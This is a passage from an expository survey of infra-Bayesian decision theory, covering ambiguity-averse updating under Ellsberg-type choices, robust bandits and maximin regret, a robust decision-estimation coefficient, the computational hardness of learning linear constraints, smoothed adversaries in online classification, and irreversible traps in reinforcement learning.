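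Siniscalchi is not persuaded by the sunk-cost example, since the fee only determines which game the player enters and the same difference appears without any fee, but shares the misgivings about dropping consequentialism. Suppose the urn holds 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones. If yellow pays 1, planning to bet on black and planning to bet on red both guarantee 2/3. To protect a plan to bet on black, one of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules discards every possible mix of balls except 30 of each colour. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the player is then certain that red has a probability of ½. If yellow pays 0, the player keeps every possible mix, and the probability of red could be anything from ½ to 1. Whether the player is uncertain about the odds therefore depends on what yellow would have paid, even though the urn and the news are the same.

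The infra-Bayesian update avoids this oddity because it discards no models. The lost payoff affects the value of each bet through the offset, but it doesn't change what the player thinks the urn may contain.

Siniscalchi also doubts that a misapplied habit explains the experiments, because the results recur across countries and age groups. This is weak evidence, since a habit learned from everyday bargaining would be widespread too. Siniscalchi cites other experiments that try to control for such habits, and these are more direct evidence.

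Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but thinks a better account is possible, in which a rational person seeks robust choices. These choices can depend on the menu, as in the wager with many gods. Hill (2020) defends the theories by arguing that economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better definition removes the conflict. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit the field's pioneers with exposing a gap in Bayesian theory, which doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable.

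### What each repair gives up

| Approach | Can choose a dominated act | Can refuse free information | Lets lost payoffs affect the choice | Needs a larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule for each model, naive | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bayes' rule for each model, sophisticated | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rectangular set | No | No | No | Often |
| Discarding models, as Hanany and Klibanoff do | No | No | Yes | No |
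| Infra-Bayesian update | No | No | Yes | No |

The entry for rectangular sets and free information depends on whether the player also uses the enlarged set to evaluate the option of not hearing the news. A player who will never hear about yellow has no need to enlarge the set, and can bet on black or yellow for a guarantee of 2/3. If the player enlarges the set only when news is coming, avoiding the news is attractive again. To remove this incentive, the player must use the enlarged set for both options, which makes each worth 1/3.

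The infra-Bayesian update fails Al-Najjar and Weinstein's requirement that only facts should change beliefs. A reader of the posts that introduced the theory raised the same issue, asking why an agent that has seen the evidence should care what its earlier self wanted. Kosoy replied that the same question applies to Bayes' rule. Learning theorists prove guarantees about an agent's performance as judged from the start, so an agent built to achieve them should keep judging its decisions from that point. This is a good reason for a designer who wants those guarantees, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a decision should depend only on what can still happen.

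Keeping to the original point of view also takes more work. A Bayesian can wait for the evidence and then plan only for the branch that occurred. Hanany and Klibanoff's player must first find the best plan for every branch, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of observations. The infra-Bayesian agent must at least know what the other branches would have been worth. Aryal and colleagues' program avoids some of this work by tracking only the set's existing corners, since updating never creates new ones. So far it handles only problems in which the state never changes, such as bandits. For problems where the agent can always get from any state to any other, one of the theory's developers suspects that an agent could remember only its current state and lose little, but has not published a proof.

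## Learning which constraints nature obeys

An agent that updates its set of models consistently may still have started with the wrong set. The owner of the pipe with two outlets, for example, may not know whether some of the water leaks away. The owner can find out only by pumping water through the pipe, which may hold for the first thousand litres and leak afterwards. Learning theorists have worked out how much reward an agent must give up while it learns which constraints nature obeys, and when it cannot learn them safely.

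### Robust bandits

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) turned this problem into a game that later papers call a robust bandit. The learner knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm. Nature secretly picks one hypothesis h at the start and has to keep to it. Each of the T rounds has three steps.

1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. Nature picks any distribution in the credal set h(x).
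3. The learner sees an outcome y from that distribution and collects a known reward r(x, y).

Nature can pick a different distribution every time and can react to what the learner did earlier, as long as it stays inside the sets that h allows. Let V be the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, which is the maximum over arms of the minimum expected reward over h(x). The learner's regret is

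**T · V − the learner's expected total reward.**

This maximin regret compares the learner with someone who knows the true constraints but not what nature will do within them.

Suppose two arms each pay 1 or 0. Under hypothesis 1, the first arm pays with probability at least 0.6 and the second with probability at least 0.2. Hypothesis 2 reverses these figures. V is 0.6 under either hypothesis. The learner could start with the first arm and switch permanently to the second if the first arm's average reward falls clearly below 0.6.

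If hypothesis 2 is true and nature holds the first arm at 0.2, the learner soon notices and switches. If nature keeps the first arm at 0.6 or more, the learner never discovers that hypothesis 2 is true, but it has no regret. Nature might set the first arm to 0.7 for 1,000 rounds and then to 0.2 to mislead the learner. The average then takes another 250 rounds to fall to 0.6, and until then the learner has earned as much as the benchmark requires. The learner therefore only needs to react when its reward falls short of what it expected, and doesn't need to identify the true constraints.

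*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a reason for learning constraints instead of complete models. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself. If Bob plays a strategy outside the class, every complete model that Alice considers is false, but an incomplete hypothesis, such as "Bob never bids more than 100", can still be true.

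### When nature is milder than feared

Several hypotheses can be true at once, like the two laws about the pipe. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret against every hypothesis in its class must then earn, on average, about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. So the learner need not settle for too little when nature is harmless, even though its benchmark is a worst-case value.

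Suppose the learner also considers hypothesis 3, under which the second arm pays with probability at least 0.9 and the first with probability at least 0.2. In fact, the first arm always pays with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.95. All three hypotheses are true, and the third guarantees 0.9, so a learner with low regret must average about 0.9 or more. Staying with the first arm until it pays less than expected no longer works, because it never does, so the learner must also try the second arm.

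Without hypothesis 3, the learner could stay with the first arm forever and have no regret, although it would forgo 0.35 a round. The learner reliably benefits from a mild nature only if some hypothesis in its class describes how mild nature is.

### Why the benchmark is not the best policy in hindsight

If there are only a few arms, the learner can meet a stricter standard by using Exp3, an algorithm that picks arms at random and gradually favours those that have given high rewards. Its total reward stays close to that of the best single arm in hindsight, even against an adversary with no constraints. Since the best arm under the true hypothesis would have given a reward of at least V on average in every round, Exp3 also has low maximin regret, and it achieves this without using any hypotheses. But its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of arms, which is a problem in tasks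 with many steps, where each arm is a complete policy and the number of policies can be enormous.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved that no algorithm can avoid this difficulty if the standard is the best policy in hindsight. They study a learner that plays T episodes of H steps each against an opponent whose actions it cannot see. Their hardest case works like a combination lock. A secret code of H bits determines the right action at each step, and only a run without mistakes earns the high reward at the end. The opponent shuffles the labels of the states in every episode, so the learner cannot tell after a step whether it was right. With 20 steps there are about a million possible codes. In general, the regret is at least of the order of

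**min(√(2ᴴT), T),**

which means that it grows in proportion to the number of episodes until T is about 2ᴴ.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives a simpler example of how unreasonable the hindsight standard can be. Both players choose 0 or 1 at every step, and the learner earns 1 if their choices at the last step match. The opponent chooses at random, so the learner wins half the time whatever it does. Suppose there are 21 steps and 1,000 episodes. The opponent's first 20 choices have about a million possible sequences, so nearly every episode will almost certainly have a different one. In hindsight, a policy that used a table to match each sequence to the opponent's 21st choice would have won nearly every time. The learner therefore has a regret of about 500 because it couldn't predict random choices. Its maximin regret is zero, because no policy can guarantee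 winning more than half the time.

The combination lock is also not a problem under the maximin benchmark. The opponent controls both the reward and the moves between states, so it could have withheld the high reward altogether. A learner that never finds the code therefore loses no reward that it could have guaranteed.

Tian and colleagues adopted the maximin benchmark for this reason and gave an algorithm whose regret grows as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of each state's value and, within each state, raises the probability of actions that have done well. It does not learn how the game works, which would be impossible without seeing the opponent's actions. The result also applies to robust MDPs, because nature's choice of transition probabilities is equivalent to a move by an opponent whose actions are hidden.

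### The robust decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy looked for a single quantity that would measure how hard any class of constraints is to learn. They extended the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had defined for ordinary models. The idea is that a good action should either earn nearly as much as the true hypothesis guarantees or produce evidence about which hypothesis is true.

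Let F be the learner's current forecast of the outcome of each action, and let f(a) be the expected reward of action a under that forecast. A hypothesis M has a best worst-case value V(M). The distance D(F(a) → M(a)) measures how far the forecast for action a is from the nearest distribution that M allows, so it is zero if M could have produced the forecast. The learner picks odds p over actions, and an imagined critic picks weights μ on hypotheses that add up to at most 1. The coefficient is

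**the min over p of the max over μ of E[V(M) − f(a)], subject to E[D²(F(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².**

The limit ε² stops the critic from relying on hypotheses that the learner's actions would soon expose. D is the Hellinger distance. For two single distributions P and Q, D² = 1 − Σₓ √(P(x)Q(x)), where the sum is over outcomes x.

In the two-arm example, suppose the forecast is that both arms pay with probability 0.5. Hypotheses 1 and 2 each guarantee 0.1 more. For the first arm, the forecast's squared distance is about 0.005 from hypothesis 1 and 0 from hypothesis 2. For the second arm, these distances are swapped. A learner that pulls only the first arm gets no evidence about hypothesis 2, so the critic can put its full weight on it, and the shortfall is 0.1. If the learner pulls each arm half the time, the average squared distance is about 0.0025 for both hypotheses. With ε² at 0.00025, the critic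 can use a total weight of only about 0.1, and the shortfall drops to 0.01.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm makes a forecast every round, chooses its action at random with the probabilities that minimise this shortfall, and drops hypotheses that the forecasts have contradicted too often. Its regret is at most about 2T times the coefficient for the least favourable forecast, plus a term for forecasts that overestimate the reward. If the total forecasting error stays bounded, ε falls as 1/√T. The table shows how regret then grows, leaving out the regret that forecasting adds.

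| Coefficient shrinks in proportion to | Regret at most of order | Regret at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | not covered |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The upper and lower bounds don't match, so the coefficient doesn't determine the exact regret rate. But if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no learner can keep its regret below T raised to a fixed power less than 1. If it shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the learner can forecast well enough, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm achieves such a bound.

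The forecasts come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's forecast whenever the hypothesis rules that forecast out. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The bettor for a true hypothesis would profit steadily from bad forecasts, but its wealth can't exceed that fixed total, so the forecasts can't be bad for long. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1 percent chance of failure, the squared distances between the forecasts and a true hypothesis add up to at most about 12, however many rounds there are.

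Another bettor, a pessimist, profits when forecasts overestimate the reward. The market needs this bettor because a forecast can satisfy a constraint and still be too high. If the constraint is that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7 and nature always gives 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 satisfies the constraint, but the learner would keep expecting more than it gets.

For episodic robust MDPs with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, this approach gives a regret of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes, against H²(SAT²)^(1/3) for the algorithm of Tian and colleagues. The new bound grows more slowly with T. The two bounds are not fully comparable, because Appel and Kosoy limit the total reward of an episode to about 1, which accounts for the extra factor of H in the other bound. Ignoring that factor, constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A. With 10 states and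 4 actions, that is 40 million episodes.

The new algorithm also has no efficient implementation, whereas the older one is fast. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret here when the learner cannot see nature's choices.

### Unknown linear laws

Kosoy and Pathak asked when a learner can achieve √T regret with a reasonable amount of computation. Kosoy had already proved that this regret is possible for a large class of robust bandits, but without any limit on the computing time. In the case they solved, the arm x and the outcome y are both lists of numbers, the reward is linear in them, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome:

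**Cy + Bx + d = 0.**

The learner doesn't know C, B or d. A leaky pipe would satisfy an equation of this form, y₁ + y₂ − cx = 0, where c is the unknown share of the water that gets through. At the earlier prices, pumping a litre guarantees 0.5c and costs 0.3, so the owner should pump only if c is above 0.6. Nature can still divide the water between the outlets in any way. The equation only has to hold on average, so individual meter readings may break it.

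The first algorithm works in blocks of n rounds. It combines each arm and average outcome into one vector, w = (1, x, y). The true law confines w to a subspace, and the learner gradually works out which parts of that subspace nature uses, recording them as an ellipsoid around the origin.

1. Start with a ball of radius 1/√n as the ellipsoid.
2. For each arm, treat an average outcome as possible if the corresponding w lies inside the ellipsoid.
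3. If some arm has no possible outcome, choose it. Otherwise, choose the arm with the best worst case over its possible outcomes.
4. Play the chosen arm n times and average the outcomes.
5. If the resulting w lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid towards it. Then go back to step 2.

The learner starts by underestimating what nature can do, so its estimates of the arms are too optimistic, apart from small errors due to noise. If a block's average outcome falls inside the ellipsoid, the learner has earned about as much as it expected, which is at least V minus an error of order 1/√n. If the average falls outside, the learner may have earned much less in that block, but the ellipsoid's volume grows by a constant factor. This can happen only about log n times before the ellipsoid covers everything nature can do. The learner never discovers options that nature doesn't use, but this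 doesn't reduce its earnings.

The total regret is therefore of order n log n for the surprising blocks plus T/√n for the others. It is lowest, at about T^(2/3), when n is also about T^(2/3). With a million rounds, each block has 10,000 rounds and the regret is around 10,000 before constants and logarithms.

This method's weakness is that it finishes a block even when the first few outcomes are far outside the ellipsoid. Kosoy and Pathak's second algorithm replaces the ellipsoid's sharp edge with a penalty, much as Hansen and Sargent did for sets of models. Nature may choose any outcome, but outcomes far from those already seen add to the arm's score. The learner plays the arm with the best worst-case score, updates the average after every round, and ends the block once the average has strayed far enough for the block's length. A large deviation ends a block within a few rounds, but a small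 one may take thousands. This reduces the regret to about √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement when they gave it their notes.

No learner can do much better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and their regret is known to be at least of order √T. In a linear bandit, the average reward is an unknown linear function of the arm.

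The bound depends on transversality, a condition that rules out laws that barely touch the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the law restricts the average outcome to a straight line. If the line passes through the centre, moving it by 0.01 hardly changes the part inside the disc. If it passes 0.99 from the centre, the part inside the disc is 0.28 long, and moving the line outwards by 0.01 shrinks it to a point. A tiny error in the estimated law could then greatly change the learner's estimate of what nature can do.

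### Small changes that make learning intractable

This result applies only when the set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small changes to these assumptions make the problem NP-hard.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex (non-negative amounts that add up to 1) | NP-hard |
| Arms form a simplex | Easy, using Exp3 on its corners |
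| Arms form a polytope, such as a cube in many dimensions | NP-hard |
| The coefficients C may depend linearly on the arm | NP-hard |

The first row matters for physical laws because amounts of water or energy cannot be negative. The pipe has only two outlets and is easy to analyse, but there is probably no fast method that works for every problem of that type with many outlets.

The proof for the cube uses a network of people, some of whom know each other. Each arm assigns every person a number between −1 and 1. For each pair of acquaintances, the law sets one outcome coordinate proportional to the difference between their numbers. The reward is one further coordinate, which nature can make as negative as the ball allows. Larger differences leave less room in the ball for a negative reward. The agent therefore does best by giving each person 1 or −1 so that as many pairs of acquaintances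 as possible have opposite numbers. Finding the best split is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

In this proof, the agent already knows the law and still can't work out what to do. Learning is at least as hard, because an agent that knew the law could run any fast learner against a simulated nature and use the arms the learner settled on.

Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. In another of Kosoy and Pathak's examples, each hypothesis is that the members of a particular secret group of k people all know each other. An arm is also a group of k people, and its reward is the share of pairs in it who know each other. Anyone who knows the secret group can pick it. But nature can show the learner the whole network of who knows whom, the same one every round, and any group of k mutual acquaintances in it could be the secret one. The learner has all the information it needs after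 one round, but to earn the full reward it must find such a group, which is NP-hard.

### Adversaries with limited aim

Research on online classification has found other constraints that make learning possible. A learner sees one item at a time, predicts whether its label is 0 or 1, and then sees the true label. Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label depends on whether the number is above an unknown cutoff. The cutoff is easy to learn if the numbers come independently from one distribution, but impossible to learn if an adversary can choose any number. The adversary presents ½, declares the prediction wrong, and then presents the midpoint of whichever half can still contain the cutoff. It can repeat this forever because some cutoff always fits all the labels so far.

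A smoothed adversary cannot choose numbers that precisely, because it must draw each one from a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times that of some fixed distribution, such as the uniform one. If the fixed distribution is uniform on [0, 1] and σ is 0.1, the chance that a number lands in a given interval is at most ten times the interval's length. After ten halvings, the interval that may contain the cutoff is about 0.001 long, so each number has at most a 1 percent chance of landing in it.

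As Kosoy and Pathak note, the distributions that a smoothed adversary can choose from form a credal set, so the adversary is a special case of nature in a robust bandit. But research on smoothed adversaries usually assumes that the learner knows this set, and usually measures regret against the best classifier in hindsight, which is a harder standard to meet.

Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, allow the adversary's distributions to come from any class and ask which classes permit learning. The answer depends on how much probability the adversary can put on regions where the remaining classifiers disagree. In the example, two candidate cutoffs disagree on the region between them. For standard types of classifier, the learner can beat an adversary that fixes its choices in advance exactly when, for every positive probability, there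 is a limit on how many times in succession the adversary can target such regions with at least that probability. Some restrictions are too weak to make learning possible. For example, an adversary that had to present the number 0 half the time but could choose freely otherwise could still force mistakes in a fixed share of the rounds.

An adversary that reacts to the learner can be harder to beat, and the conditions for learning are stricter. For linear classifiers, however, Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that the same classes of distributions are learnable whether or not the adversary reacts. They also give a single algorithm for linear classifiers that works for every learnable class without being told which one applies, so the learner can benefit from a constraint it never identifies. It is still unknown whether such an algorithm exists for all types of classifier.

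### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The regret bounds for robust bandits assume that a bad choice does limited damage. The true hypothesis allows the same distributions for an arm in every round, so one bad pull cannot lower the guarantee for later rounds. Episodic problems also limit the damage, because each episode starts afresh. In many real decisions, however, a bad choice can do lasting damage.

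*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) defines learnability for an agent that lives forever and discounts the future by a factor γ. The total loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret tends to zero in every environment in the class as γ approaches 1. A trap is a state that keeps the regret from tending to zero, however close γ gets to 1.

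The Heaven or Hell problem from the section on caution contains a trap. If the agent goes left on its first move with probability p, its regret is 1 − p when left leads to Heaven and p when left leads to Hell. The two regrets add up to 1 for every policy and every γ, so they cannot both tend to zero, and the pair of environments is not learnable.

A long setback is not a trap if it ends, because its share of the total loss shrinks as γ approaches 1. Being stuck for the first 1,000 steps accounts for about 10 percent of the total loss when γ is 0.9999, but only 0.1 percent when γ is 0.999999. The catastrophe in the trap bandit experiment, with a loss of 1,000, was not a trap either, because the agent could carry on afterwards. As a rule of thumb, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* suggests that a class of environments is learnable if no mistake made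 over a short period causes too much loss in any of them. Bandits meet this condition, as do environments with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other.

The infra-Bayesian definition replaces each environment with a worst-case hypothesis and measures regret against the best worst-case value under that hypothesis. If a countable class of hypotheses is learnable and the prior gives each one a positive weight, the policies that minimise the prior-weighted average regret learn the whole class. Their average regret is no higher than that of a family of policies that learns the class, so it tends to zero. The regret under a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 is at most 100 times the average, so it tends to zero as well. This is the formal basis for Kosoy's claim, discussed in the section on prior weights, that a patient agent secures about as much as the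 true hypothesis allows.

A theorist can make the Heaven or Hell problem learnable by putting both environments into a single worst-case hypothesis. The lowest worst-case loss is then one half, which the agent achieves by tossing a coin, so its regret is zero. But this only lowers the standard, and the agent still has an even chance of ending up in the bad state forever.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* acknowledges that neither theory has a good account of what an agent should do when its environment may contain traps. The most obvious trap in the real world is death. An agent cannot learn about such a trap by trying it, so it needs prior knowledge or a mentor.
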